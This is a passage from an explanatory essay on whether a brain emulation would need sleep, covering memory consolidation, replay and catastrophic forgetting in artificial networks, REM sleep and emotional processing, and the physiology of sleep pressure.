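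| | After 1 day | After 30 days | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consolidation (c = 1 percent) | 97% | 48% | 25% |
| Half the normal rate (c = 0.5 percent) | 97% | 44% | 14% |
| No consolidation (c = 0) | 97% | 41% | 0% |

After a month, the three emulations would still be hard to tell apart. After a year, one would have kept a quarter of that day's memories and another none. Real memories also fade from the cortex, and nobody knows the true rates in people, but the delay before the difference shows doesn't depend on these exact numbers.

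We can only infer what such a life would be like, because no patient has had a working hippocampus but no consolidation at all. Over the first days, the emulated person would probably seem normal, apart from any sleepiness. They could follow conversations and, unlike H.M., remember what happened yesterday. After several months, they would remember their life before the scan and the past few weeks, with a growing gap in between. They might know that they had started a new job but not how they came to take it. Skills and facts that fit closely with what they already knew would probably suffer less.

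Without consolidation, an emulation would also lose some memories from before the scan. If memories can depend on the hippocampus for years, as the worst cases of amnesia suggest, the scan would copy some that were not yet consolidated. Memories from the last months or years before the scan would then fade. The emulation would keep working and could still learn from day to day, but it would become less and less like the person the original would have been.

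The builders might try to compensate by making the cortex learn faster. That would risk the kind of damage seen in the penguin simulation, where a few intense weeks on one subject could distort what the person knew about related ones. They could instead stop memories in the hippocampus from fading, which would set d to zero. The person would then remember events for longer but might be slow to draw general lessons from them. The hippocampus would also have to hold far more than it does in a biological brain, and new memories might interfere with one another there.

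The outcome would be much milder if most consolidation happens through waking replay. Mice that had lost most of their NREM sleep could still form lasting memories, so an emulation might get by on much less sleep than the original. But the mice may have got the replay they needed during their remaining sleep, so this result is not evidence that an emulation could give up sleep entirely.

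## Replay in artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks learn, but they have no tissue to repair and no waste to clear. If a network needs time offline, the need must come from how it learns or processes information, and an emulation might need time offline for the same reason.

### Losing task A by learning task B

When McClelland's network learned about penguins, it lost some of what it had learned about other birds. AI researchers now usually call this catastrophic forgetting, and it still happens in large modern networks. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B to identify 40 kinds of relationship in sentences, such as the one between a person and their city of residence. They split the 40 into eight tasks and trained the model on one task after another. The model answered 97.5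 percent of the first task's questions correctly right after training on it, but none of them after training on the second task.

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, traced the cause of this forgetting in a network small enough to inspect. It had 100 inputs, one for each pixel of a 10-by-10 image, and four outputs, one for each image it had to recognize. Two images made up task A and two made up task B. If the images shared fewer than 12 pixels, the network could learn A and then B and still recognize all four. If they shared many more, it learned B and then mistook both A images for B images. Training on B had strengthened the connections from the shared pixels to the B outputs. When the network was shown an A image again, the shared pixels activated a B output more strongly than the remaining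 pixels activated the correct output. Training adjusts connections only to reduce errors on the current examples, so training on B did not correct the errors it caused on A.

### Three ways to revisit old material

The simplest remedy is experience replay. Programmers save some examples from task A and mix them into the training for task B, so that each adjustment has to suit both tasks. This is McClelland's interleaved learning with a sample of stored examples, and the network never has to stop. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes a network that learned 18 tasks in sequence. Without replay, it was near chance on most of the earlier tasks. With replay, its accuracy was at least 95 percent on almost every task it had learned, at every stage of training.

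Generative replay avoids storing examples by training a network to imitate what it has already seen, then mixing these imitations into later training. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) reports that this works surprisingly well on toy problems. It is less reliable on harder ones, since the network must be able to imitate everything it ever learned. Kim and Choi tested a version for language models that also uses an earlier copy of the model as a teacher. It raised one model's final accuracy from 25 to 64 percent on a set of banking questions, but lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 37 to 33 percent on relationship tasks.

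Tadros and colleagues, who include Maxim Bazhenov, developed a third remedy that is closer to sleep. After the network learns each task, it goes through an offline phase:

1. The program changes the network's units so that each one either fires or stays silent, like a neuron.
2. It feeds random noise to the inputs. Pixels that were usually bright in past training switch on more often, but no old image appears.
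3. Activity spreads from the inputs through the network's existing connections.
4. A connection strengthens if the units at both ends fire in sequence. It weakens if the receiving unit fires while the sending unit is silent.
5. After many repetitions, the program changes the units back, and normal use or training resumes.

The rule in step 4 is Hebbian and needs no correct answers. The network's own connections determine what it replays. While the network received noise, units that had responded most to the learned digits fired more often than randomly chosen units. In the four-image network, connections from pixels unique to task A came to inhibit the task B outputs, so an A image suppressed the wrong answers and the network could recognize it again.

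Tadros and colleagues also tested larger networks on ten categories of image, taught two at a time. The table gives the percentage of all ten categories' test images that the networks classified correctly at the end:

| Training | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Color photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| The same, with a sleep-like phase after each task | 48 | 42 | 45 |
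| Replay of 0.75 percent of old examples | 80 | 55 | 39 |
| Replay and sleep-like phases | 86 | 68 | 58 |
| All tasks at once | 98 | 88 | 72 |

Accuracy in the first row is about 20 percent because the network remembers only the last of five tasks. The sleep-like phases recovered roughly a third to a half of the lost accuracy without any stored images. On digits and clothing, storing less than 1 percent of the old images worked better than the sleep-like phases. The benefit of the sleep-like phase shrinks as more images are stored. When Tadros and colleagues added it to a stronger replay method, accuracy on digits rose from 53 to 70 percent with 50 stored images but stayed at about 93 percent with 2,000.

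Some of the recovery also comes with a loss of newer learning. A network trained on one set of bird photographs and then another scored 5 percent on the first set and 95 percent on the second. With sleep-like phases, it scored 63 and 45 percent. The average rose only from 50 to 54 percent, so the main effect was to make performance on the two sets more even.

Similar methods work in networks that always use spikes. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* reports that learning a second task reduced performance on the first to chance. Mixing the two tasks during training prevented this, as did alternating the new training with periods of sleep.

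People usually learn many things before going to bed, so Bazhenov, Delanois and Krishnan (2026), in *Not Just After One*, trained networks on up to five tasks in a row before a single sleep-like phase. Before that phase, the networks had almost completely forgotten every task but the last. Afterward, they had regained a significant part of their accuracy across all the tasks, though recovery declined gradually as the number of tasks increased. Most connections weakened during the phase and a few strengthened, much as in selective renormalization. The old knowledge must still have been present in the connections, even though the networks could no longer use it. If brains are similar, an emulation that put off sleep for a while might get back much of what it seemed to have lost.

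### Sleep-like phases in language models

A language model normally keeps the text of a conversation in a temporary store, while its long-term connection strengths stay fixed. When the text leaves the store, the model can no longer use it. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare this to the amnesia of patients such as H.M. They gave models an offline phase in which the model first transfers recent information into newly activated connections. In the second part, which they call dreaming, it writes practice material for itself and trains on the pieces that seem most useful.

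One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage that was no longer in its context. The model answered 31.9 percent correctly with no training on the passage, 48.9 percent after the full sleep phase, and 35.7 percent after a sleep phase without dreaming.

In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. When the temporary store is full, the model stops taking input and goes over the stored text several times. Each pass updates a set of fast-changing connections. After the last pass, the program clears the text. In one test, the model had to work out what a row of ones and zeros would become after 32 steps of a fixed rule. It was right about 10 percent of the time after one pass, 20 percent after two and more than 30 percent after three or four.

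Both methods show that extra processing between reading and answering can help, but they are weaker evidence that the processing has to happen offline. Lee and colleagues varied the number of passes and put the extra work in a pause so that the model could answer quickly afterward. Behrouz and colleagues' model did better than an earlier one that consolidates only while in use, but it also had additional training and new connections. Neither group compared the same processing during a pause and during normal use, which would settle the matter.

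### Replay without downtime

A network that needs to revisit old material may not need to stop working to do it. Experience replay normally runs alongside new learning, but designers can also schedule it for separate phases. In *SIESTA* (2023), a network rehearses stored examples only during a sleep phase after every 120,000 new examples.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, compared the two schedules in a network that learned handwritten digits in five tasks and could store 1,000 old images. Without replay, its final accuracy was about 19 percent. It reached 88.5 percent with the best schedule of offline "nights", in which it stopped after each pass through a task's images to replay old ones, and 91.6 percent with a little replay alongside every batch of new images and no nights.

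The network avoided interference in two ways. Replay could change a connection only if the unit at either end was not responding to the current images. Units that had just fired were also silenced for the next batch, which freed more connections for replay. Zhang and colleagues compare this rotation to local sleep and to the OFF periods that Driessen's team induced in mice. Halving the activity of recently used units, instead of silencing them, gave only 89.9 percent. This resembles the result in mice, where steady silencing worked less well than alternation.

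The network that replayed only at night also performed worse during the day. It classified 87.6 percent of incoming images correctly before training on them, compared with 97.7 percent for the network with continuous replay. After each switch to a new task, its accuracy on the old ones fell by as much as 38 percentage points on average and stayed low until the next night. The corresponding fall with continuous replay was 1.5 points.

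Continuous replay isn't always better, however. It took 8.8 minutes of computing instead of 1.4. On a second set of test images, a network with nights came within 0.3 points of it. With only 200 stored images, the two schedules were about equal, at 83.0 and 82.7 percent. Adding nights to continuous replay also raised accuracy slightly, from 91.6 to 92.4 percent. But the network didn't need nights to avoid catastrophic forgetting. It also didn't need the special rules for choosing connections, since a standard method that mixes stored examples into ordinary training scored 91.5 percent.

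Some networks can also do without replaying old tasks. In a short offline step after each task, Kim and Choi's program goes back over only that task's examples and records which input patterns the network relied on. Later training makes smaller changes to how the connections respond to those patterns. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way had an accuracy of 77 percent after all eight relationship tasks, compared with 38 percent after ordinary training.

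### A network of springs that does better with breaks

*Why do continual physical learners need sleep?* (Elmeligy, Pashine and Schwarz, 2026) makes the best case for downtime with an even simpler learner, a simulated network of 128 points joined by springs. The network learns by changing the stiffness of its springs until a pull in one place produces the right tension in another.

Suppose that a force pushes or pulls on the two ends of one spring. Let *f* be the share of that load which the spring itself carries, with the rest of the network carrying the remainder. Changing the spring's stiffness a little can affect what the network does only in proportion to *f*(1 − *f*) at most. This is zero if the spring carries everything or nothing. Adding it up over all the springs gives the network's capacity to learn, *C*. If *P* is the sum of the squared differences between each spring's *f* and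 the average, then

*C* + *P* = constant

because the total of all the *f*s can't change. Training made some springs dominant and others nearly useless, which raised *P* and lowered *C* by the same amount. The networks became worse at learning new tasks.

To repair a network, Elmeligy and colleagues softened the springs with a high *f* and stiffened those with a low one. The estimate of each spring's *f* came from how much that spring stretched when random forces shook the network. Performing a task at the same time also stretched the springs, so the estimate became *f* + *κ*, where *κ* is zero or more. This made the springs used for the task seem too dominant, and the repair softened them. In all 50 simulated networks, repair during tasks was worse than no repair. Repair between tasks helped, as long as some of the tasks were new.

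Only the softening had to happen offline. The error *κ* can make a spring look too dominant but never too weak, so a network can safely stiffen weak springs while it works. Stiffening during tasks and softening offline worked about as well as doing both offline. Turrigiano's laboratory found a similar division in rats, whose neurons recovered during wakefulness from firing too little and during sleep from firing too much.

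The springs support Tononi and Cirelli's argument that the day's activity is a misleading guide to which synapses to weaken. But the conflict arises because the only signal of a spring's importance is its own movement. Elmeligy and colleagues note that repair could continue while the network is in use if the two sources of movement could be distinguished, or if idle regions were repaired while others worked. An emulation's operators could read every synaptic strength directly, but they would still have to decide which synapses mattered, and the emulated brain's own rules would keep using local signals.

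### How far the comparison goes

Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, in which a program compares the output with the correct answer and works backward to adjust every connection. Brains probably don't learn this way. In *Toward Lifelong Learning in Equilibrium Propagation*, Kubo, Delanois and Bazhenov (2025) used a more brain-like method with local rules, in which each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. Their networks also forgot catastrophically, but sleep-like phases reduced the forgetting, and replaying 2 percent of the old examples during training reduced it further. Zhang's network also used local rules, so neither the forgetting nor the remedies depend on backpropagation.

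A bigger difference is that experience replay uses exact copies of past inputs, usually labeled with the right answers, and a brain has no such stored copies. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) compared replay in mammals and in networks and identified several features of biological replay that the networks lacked. The sleep-like phase of Tadros and colleagues needs no stored examples, but it recovers less than experience replay does.

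The usual tests are also harsher than ordinary life. The network is trained only on task A and then only on task B, while a person meets old friends and familiar words every day, which is a kind of interleaving. But a person also has far more to remember than ten kinds of image.

Language models are usually not trained while in use, so they can run continuously without overwriting what they learned in training. This is not evidence that a brain could do the same, because a brain keeps learning while it works.

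Zhang's network is a better comparison, since it learned and worked at the same time. But its program could deliver any stored image to any layer at any moment. In a waking brain, acetylcholine seems to suppress the signals from the hippocampus that the cortex would need for consolidation. A faithful emulation would have this same obstacle, which is absent from all of these networks.

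## REM sleep and emotional processing

Replay and synaptic renormalization occur mainly in NREM sleep. The best-known theory of REM sleep's function concerns emotion. Memories of a fright or a humiliation usually become less painful after a few weeks, although we still know what happened. In 2009 Matthew Walker and Els van der Helm proposed that REM sleep causes this change. Their hypothesis is called "sleep to forget, sleep to remember" because the sleeper is thought to forget the emotion but remember the event.

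### How the sting could fade

Much of a person's reaction to an upsetting memory depends on the amygdala, a brain region that responds to threats and other important events. During REM sleep, the amygdala and the hippocampus are both active, and high levels of acetylcholine help them communicate. But the locus coeruleus almost stops firing, so noradrenaline falls to its lowest level. Walker and van der Helm argued that the brain can therefore reactivate an upsetting memory without the surge of noradrenaline that accompanied the event, and that this strengthens the memory while weakening the emotional reaction to it.

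*Experimentally induced REM sleep fragmentation affects psychophysiological habituation to emotional stimuli* (Viselli, Salfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version in which NREM and REM sleep have different roles. Replay in NREM sleep stores the facts of an event. In REM sleep, low noradrenaline lets some synapses weaken, and the brain comes to treat the event as familiar. Bursts of noradrenaline during restless REM sleep would keep the event feeling new.

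Other researchers think that sleep preserves the feeling in a memory along with the facts. *Sleep Preserves Physiological Arousal in Emotional Memory* (2019) reports this result and suggests that it might be useful because a strong feeling helps an animal decide quickly when it meets the same danger again.

### Brain scans and unpleasant pictures

After a night without any sleep, people's amygdalas respond more strongly to emotional material, but they have also missed NREM sleep. *Selective suppression of rapid eye movement sleep increases next-day negative affect* (2020), a brain-imaging study of 42 healthy volunteers, targeted REM sleep. The morning after researchers suppressed it, participants were in a worse mood, and their amygdalas responded more strongly when they were socially excluded during the experiment. However, they did not rate the exclusion as more upsetting, and they were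 no worse at talking themselves out of the feeling.

Wassing, Lakbila-Kamal and colleagues studied people with varying degrees of insomnia (*Restless REM sleep impedes overnight amygdala adaptation*, 2019). The amygdala's response to an emotional experience fell overnight in people with unbroken REM sleep, but it fell less in people whose REM sleep was more restless. This fits the noradrenaline account, but people with severe insomnia differ from good sleepers in many other ways, which might also explain the result.

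Viselli and colleagues avoided this problem by breaking up the REM sleep of 17 good sleepers. Each spent two nights in the laboratory at least four weeks apart. On one night they wore a bracelet that vibrated during REM sleep, just strongly enough to rouse the brain briefly. They slept about seven hours on both nights, but the vibrations cut REM sleep from 86 minutes to 63 and made it far more fragmented.

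The volunteers looked at 28 pictures, half of them gruesome, before going to bed, the next morning and two days later. The heart slows briefly when a person sees a gruesome picture, and it slows more when the reaction is stronger. This slowing had diminished after the undisturbed night but not after the interrupted night. Two days after the interrupted night, it was still larger than in the comparison condition.

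This is the most direct human evidence for the hypothesis, but it has gaps. The effect on the heart was found across neutral and gruesome pictures together, so it may reflect getting used to pictures in general more than emotion. The effect did not appear in skin responses, the volunteers' own ratings or their memory. Nobody wore the bracelet during NREM sleep for comparison, so brief arousals at any time of night might do the same. Viselli and colleagues also did not measure noradrenaline directly, but used the arousals as a stand-in for it.

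In *Emotional Processing in a Nap Paradigm*, Colombo, Baldassarri and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same picture test on 80 people, half of whom took an afternoon nap. Of the 40 nappers, 20 reached REM sleep. They found the unpleasant pictures less arousing afterward, as Walker and van der Helm would expect. But their hearts slowed more than before the nap, while the hearts of the other nappers slowed less. REM sleep may not explain either change, because time spent in it predicted neither, and the REM group had also slept nearly twice as long (83 minutes against 45) and had much more deep sleep.

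The wider literature is no clearer. *Preferential consolidation of emotional reactivity during sleep* (Lipinska, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 24 studies that compared how people's reactions changed over a period of sleep and over a period awake. In the five studies with usable bodily measurements, such as heart rate, sleep had essentially no effect on reactions to unpleasant material (effect size 0.02, plausible range −0.44 to 0.49). In seven sets of ratings, people found unpleasant material slightly more arousing after sleep (0.30), the opposite of what we would expect if sleep weakened emotional reactions. One early experiment in the review found stronger reactions to unpleasant pictures after sleep rich in REM. In preliminary work reported in *Targeted memory reactivation during REM sleep* (2025), cueing memories of unpleasant pictures during REM sleep may also have increased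 the brain's later response to them.

*REM refines and rescues memory representations* (2025) proposes a theory that could reconcile these results. In this theory, REM sleep at first makes the emotional part of a memory stand out and weakens neutral details, then reduces the emotion over later nights. Most experiments last only a day or two, so they could easily end before the second phase. Almost any short-term result is therefore compatible with the theory, but following the same people for several weeks would test it.

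The "remember" half of the hypothesis has better support, at least in rodents. Lutz and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used light to suppress the hippocampus's theta rhythm, a wave of about 4 to 8 cycles per second, while mice were in REM sleep. The mice later had poorer memory both of a place where they had been frightened and of familiar objects, so the effect was not limited to emotional memories. In people, neither the nap nor the bracelet experiment found that REM sleep affected memory for unpleasant pictures.

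### Dreaming to unlearn

In 1983 Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that REM sleep has a different function, which is to remove unwanted associations. A network that stores many memories in the same connections also acquires stable states that match no memory, such as blends of several. Crick and Mitchison suspected that these states could cause fantasies, obsessions and hallucinations in an overloaded brain. They suggested that REM sleep weakens them through "reverse learning", in which the brainstem sends more or less random signals to the cortex, the cortex settles into whichever state it reaches most easily, and the synapses supporting that state weaken.

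John Hopfield and colleagues tried something similar that year in a simple artificial network, where each unit has the value +1 or −1. The network starts from a random state and settles into a stable one, *s*. The program then changes the connection between every two units *i* and *j* by

−ε × *s*ᵢ × *s*ⱼ

where ε is a small number. This makes every stable state less stable, in proportion to the square of its overlap with *s*. Two states overlap by 1 if they are identical and by 0 if they agree on only half their units.

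If *s* is a blend of three unrelated memories, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them, it agrees with each memory on about three-quarters of the units and disagrees on a quarter, so the overlap is 0.5. Reverse learning therefore weakens the blend four times as much as it weakens each real memory. Reverse learning also has to stop in time, because the network sometimes settles into a real memory, which is then weakened instead.

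If REM sleep works like this, cueing a memory during REM sleep should weaken it. Colombo and colleagues cite an experiment in which cues increased forgetting, but Lutz and colleagues cite others in which they helped. Work on mice also partly fits, because after mice learned a movement, REM sleep removed many of the new spines in their motor cortex, which made it easier to grow spines for the next task. But REM sleep also strengthened some of the new spines, so it was doing more than unlearning.

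Crick and Mitchison's proposal also implies that a person without REM sleep should confuse memories more and more over the years. A fairly simple test would be to measure false memories in people who have lost most of their REM sleep.

### Dreaming to generalize

Erik Hoel's "overfitted brain" hypothesis (2021) holds that dreams keep the brain from overfitting to its repetitive days. An artificial network overfits when it trains too long on a narrow set of examples, so that it learns their accidental details and does worse on new ones. Engineers can reduce overfitting by corrupting the examples with noise, and Hoel argues that dreams serve as this noise for the brain. Their strangeness would then be useful, because a faithful replay of the day would make the overfitting worse.

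A test would compare people's errors on examples they had practiced with their errors on new ones of the same kind:

generalization gap = error on new examples − error on practiced examples

If Hoel is right, losing dreams should widen this gap and do little harm to performance on practiced examples. If dreams only help to store memories, losing them should harm performance on both practiced and new examples. To test this, researchers would have to reduce dreaming specifically, which is difficult because people also dream in NREM sleep. *Evidence of an active role of dreaming in emotional memory processing* (2024) cites studies in which REM sleep was associated with forgetting details and applying memories to new situations. Hoel would predict this, but we would expect roughly the same result if REM sleep prunes weak synapses.

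Engineers can add noise to a network's training examples without pausing the network. A brain that added such noise while awake would hallucinate, so dreaming seems to require an offline period in both people and emulations.

### People with very little REM sleep

*Total Wake* (2021) describes a man with shrapnel damage to his brainstem, thalamus and cerebellum. He recovered, finished his education and became a lawyer and a painter. Recordings years later showed that he had about six minutes of REM sleep a night instead of the usual one and a half to two hours. The sleep researcher Peretz Lavie called him "probably the most normal person I know". Lutz and colleagues mention a patient, perhaps the same man, with brainstem damage, almost no REM sleep and no memory impairment.

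One survivor's good career can't show that nobody needs REM sleep, but antidepressants provide a much larger natural experiment. Most antidepressants, including the widely used ones that raise serotonin, strongly suppress REM sleep. According to *The Sentinel Sleep Theory* (2026), some patients have almost no REM sleep for years without notable problems in learning or forming memories. If REM sleep were the only way to make bad memories less painful, these patients should accumulate painful memories. If it were the only way to remove false associations, they should become confused.

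But the drugs also act on mood directly, so they could hide emotional harm from the loss of REM sleep. The time a person spends in REM sleep may also be the wrong measure. *Chronic antidepressant treatment rescues abnormally reduced REM sleep theta power* (2021) reports that social stress weakened the theta rhythm in rats' REM sleep and that long treatment restored it. A patient with a few minutes of strong theta activity might get much of the benefit of REM sleep.

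Development may be an exception. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (2026) notes that depriving kittens of REM sleep changed their social and emotional behavior as adults. An emulation of an adult would already have passed through this stage of development, but an emulation of a child might not have.

### A better mood after a bad night

Losing sleep usually makes people more anxious, angry and depressed, and these effects worsen with longer sleep loss. But a single night without sleep improves mood in roughly half of people with depression, though most of those who improve relapse once they sleep again.

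Researchers suspected that REM sleep contributed to depression because depressed people tend to enter it unusually early in the night. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* (2021) describes a study in which people who retained more new negative memories overnight were more depressed and had denser eye movements in REM sleep. Their REM sleep may have been storing bad experiences instead of making them less upsetting. Depriving depressed patients of only REM sleep also seemed to help them, but later research cast doubt on whether the loss of REM sleep was responsible. Some antidepressants, such as trimipramine, don't suppress REM sleep, so suppression can't be how every antidepressant works.

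The lift in mood is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Walker and van der Helm's hypothesis, under which a depressed person should feel worse after a night without REM sleep. REM sleep could still have a slower benefit, since a person might feel better for a day after missing it but still need it over a month.

### Warming the brain and keeping watch

REM sleep may have nothing to do with processing emotions or memories. Fjell and Walhovd mention a proposal, with some support from animal experiments, that REM sleep regulates the brain's temperature and prepares warm-blooded animals to wake up. The brain cools during NREM sleep, and a burst of wake-like activity would warm it again. This would explain why REM periods lengthen toward morning and why people can lose so much REM sleep without obvious mental harm. Dreams would be a by-product of this warming activity. *The Sentinel Sleep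 Theory* proposes instead that REM sleep protects an animal during its more vulnerable NREM sleep.

An emulation needs neither function, because it faces no predators and its neurons have no temperature unless the builders simulate one. If the builders do model how cooling affects neurons during NREM sleep, they can reset the temperature before the emulation wakes. But these accounts don't exclude the others, since activity that evolved to warm the brain could have taken on a computational function later.

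### Emotional memories in an emulation

If Walker and van der Helm are right, REM sleep restores calm by weakening the emotional reactions that recent memories provoke. The strength of those reactions depends on synapses in and around the amygdala, which a faithful emulation would contain even if it had no body. This emotional processing, if REM sleep performs it at all, is therefore a computational function.

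The evidence that REM sleep helps process emotion is weaker than the evidence for the functions of NREM sleep. The experiments on REM sleep and emotion are less specific than those that interrupted replay in rats or induced OFF periods in awake mice, and their results often conflict. It's also doubtful that emotional processing has to happen offline. As Lipinska and colleagues point out, people react less to unpleasant material after encountering it repeatedly while awake and safe.

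But an error here could be serious and hard to notice. Suppose that each day's troubles add an amount *a* of emotional charge, and each night removes a fraction *p* of the total. The charge a person carries at the end of the day then settles at

*a* / *p*

With invented values of 1 for *a* and 20 percent for *p*, the level settles at 5. If an edit to the emulation's sleep cut *p* to 10 percent, the level would climb toward 10, covering half the distance in about a week. The emulated person would still remember names, solve problems and do their job, but they would have twice as much fear and resentment. If emulations have experiences, their life would be worse.

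If sleep preserves feelings instead, an emulation without REM sleep might be calmer than the original, but also less wary of people who had hurt it and less attached to things that had moved it. Some people would welcome that, but it would be a change of character they hadn't chosen.

Memory and reasoning tests would not detect either change, and asking the emulation to rate upsetting events might not reveal them. After losing REM sleep, the volunteers in the 2020 imaging study gave ordinary ratings of being excluded, although their mood was worse. Testers would have to track an emulation's mood and its reactions to old grievances for months, and compare them with what people who knew the original would expect. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as missing immune signals, which can alter mood.

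## What makes a brain sleepy

In a healthy animal, sleepiness and the need for sleep usually rise and fall together, but either can occur without the other. An animal needs sleep to restore certain properties of its brain, such as the strength of synapses. Sleepiness is the signal that makes it tired and eventually puts it to sleep against its will. An emulation could get sleepy without needing sleep, because its builders might leave out the waste or fuel that made sleep necessary but still copy the circuits that force the brain to sleep.

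Animals can also become sleepy without having been awake for long. In *Activation of locus coeruleus noradrenergic neurons rapidly drives homeostatic sleep pressure*, Silverman, Chen and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate the noradrenaline neurons that help keep mice alert. The mice woke briefly and then became more inclined to sleep. Repeated stimulation made the neurons release less noradrenaline, partly because noradrenaline inhibits the cells that release it. When the researchers reduced the receptor responsible for this feedback, noradrenaline fell less and the mice stayed awake longer.

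### The two-process model

Most researchers describe sleepiness with the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, and the other is the body's daily clock. Yin, Julius and Wen (2021), in *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*, give the equations for sleep pressure in their simplest form. If H is the pressure as a fraction of its ceiling and t is the time in hours, then

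awake: dH/dt = (1 − H)/18.2

asleep: dH/dt = −H/4.2

H rises toward 1 during waking, slowing as it gets closer, and falls toward 0 during sleep. It covers about 63 percent of the remaining distance in 18.2 hours of waking or 4.2 hours of sleep. These time constants come from a study of eight healthy people. *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025) gives 8.3 and 1.7 hours for mice, so their sleep pressure rises and falls more than twice as fast as it does in people.

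If H starts at H₀, its value after t hours is

awake: H = 1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: H = H₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

For someone who is awake for 16 hours and asleep for 8, the pressure settles into a daily cycle between about 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime:

1 − (1 − 0.093) × e^(−16/18.2) = 0.62

0.623 × e^(−8/4.2) = 0.09

If the same person stays up through the night and the following day, 40 hours in all, the pressure reaches

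1 − (1 − 0.093) × e^(−40/18.2) = 0.90

The first 16 hours awake add 0.53 to sleep pressure, and the next 24 add only 0.28. Returning from 0.90 to 0.09 takes about nine and a half hours of sleep, so the model predicts that a person who misses eight hours of sleep will sleep only about an hour and a half longer than usual.

The clock is a small group of neurons that keeps roughly 24-hour time, and light resets it each day. In a 1984 version of the model, people fall asleep when H reaches an upper threshold and wake when it drops to a lower one, and the clock moves both thresholds up and down over the day. Without the clock, and with the thresholds fixed at their averages of 0.67 and 0.17, a person would stay awake for 16.8 hours and then sleep for 5.8, a cycle of about 22.6 hours, which the clock synchronizes with the day.

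We can also subtract the clock's effect from the pressure, as Yin and colleagues do:

sleepiness = H − 0.13 × c

Here c runs from about −1 at the clock's low point, which is at about six in the morning in young adults, to about 1 twelve hours later. Suppose a young adult gets up at seven and stays up all night. At six the next morning, H is 0.74 and sleepiness is 0.88. By six that evening, H has risen to 0.87, but sleepiness has fallen to 0.73. The person feels more awake after 35 hours than after 23, although the sleep pressure is higher.

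The circadian clock and the need for sleep that builds up during waking are largely separate. *The Influence of Circadian Rhythms on Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Effects* describes experiments in which animals without a working clock still had stronger slow waves after losing sleep. But the separation isn't complete, since mice lacking certain clock genes also respond abnormally to sleep loss (Lazarus, Oishi and colleagues, 2019, *Gating and the Need for Sleep*).

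Skeldon and Dijk connect the thresholds to groups of neurons that inhibit one another. While wake-promoting neurons fire, they inhibit sleep-promoting neurons, and the reverse happens during sleep. When the sleep signal is between the two thresholds, either state can last. When it rises above the upper one, only sleep is stable, and staying awake takes extra input to the wake-promoting neurons, such as light, coffee or a strong reason to stay up. An emulation with the same circuits would also need extra input to stay awake above that threshold.

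The model doesn't specify what H is. Researchers estimate it from slow-wave activity, and the equations would be the same whether it stood for a chemical or the strength of connections. No one has found a physical quantity that corresponds to the thresholds either. The model can therefore predict when an emulation would get sleepy but not whether it would need sleep.

### Adenosine and caffeine

Adenosine is the best-known candidate for a physical carrier of sleep pressure. Active neurons and astrocytes release some of their ATP, and enzymes outside the cells break it down into adenosine. This can happen even when the brain isn't short of fuel. In experiments that Bellier and colleagues review, light made astrocytes release ATP, which then broke down into adenosine. In cats kept awake for six hours, adenosine doubled in the basal forebrain, a region that helps keep the brain awake.

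Adenosine acts on sleep mainly through two receptors. A1 receptors quiet neurons that keep the brain awake and make cells in the thalamus and cortex more likely to fire in a slow rhythm. A2A receptors excite neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and these neurons inhibit the brain's arousal system. Lazarus and colleagues propose that A2A receptors allow the brain to fall asleep, while A1 receptors signal how much sleep it needs. When researchers silenced the accumbens neurons in mice, sleep became harder to trigger, but the mice still made up for lost sleep. Interesting or exciting events also quiet these neurons, which may be why people nod off when they are bored.

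Caffeine blocks both A1 and A2A adenosine receptors. The amount people usually drink blocks an estimated 25 to 50 percent of them. Caffeine still kept mice awake when they lacked A1 receptors, but not when they lacked A2A receptors, so it seems to work mainly by blocking A2A receptors. It suppresses part of the sleepiness signal for a few hours, but it doesn't remove the adenosine or meet the need for sleep. *Adenosine and Sleep* (Bjorness and Greene, 2009) adds that caffeine reduces slow-wave activity in the sleep that follows.

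Adenosine is only part of the signal that makes a brain sleepy, and it is an unreliable measure of how much sleep an animal needs. When researchers restricted animals' sleep over a longer period, adenosine stopped rising during extended waking, even though the animals presumably needed sleep more than before.

### Phosphates on synaptic proteins

Cells often change how a protein works by attaching a phosphate group to it, a process called phosphorylation. Enzymes called kinases attach the phosphates, and phosphatases remove them.

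Researchers linked the kinase SIK3 to sleep by screening more than 8,000 mice with random mutations, according to *Phosphorylation Hypothesis of Sleep*. One strain, named Sleepy, had an overactive form of SIK3. These mice spent about 250 more minutes a day in NREM sleep than ordinary mice, and their slow-wave activity was always high. They were also obese and had trouble reproducing, which could be signs of abnormal development. Their sleepiness was probably not a side effect of that, because *Somatic Genetics Analysis of Sleep in Adult Mice* reports that making the same change to SIK3 in the neurons of adult mice also made them sleepier.

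Sleepy mice help to separate the need for sleep from time spent awake. A sleep-deprived mouse has been awake for a long time and is probably stressed, whereas a Sleepy mouse has high sleep pressure even though it sleeps more than usual. Changes found in both are therefore more likely to reflect sleep pressure itself. Researchers who compared them found 80 proteins whose phosphorylation rose and fell with sleep pressure. Many of these are part of synapses, according to *The multiple roles of salt-inducible kinases in regulating physiology*.

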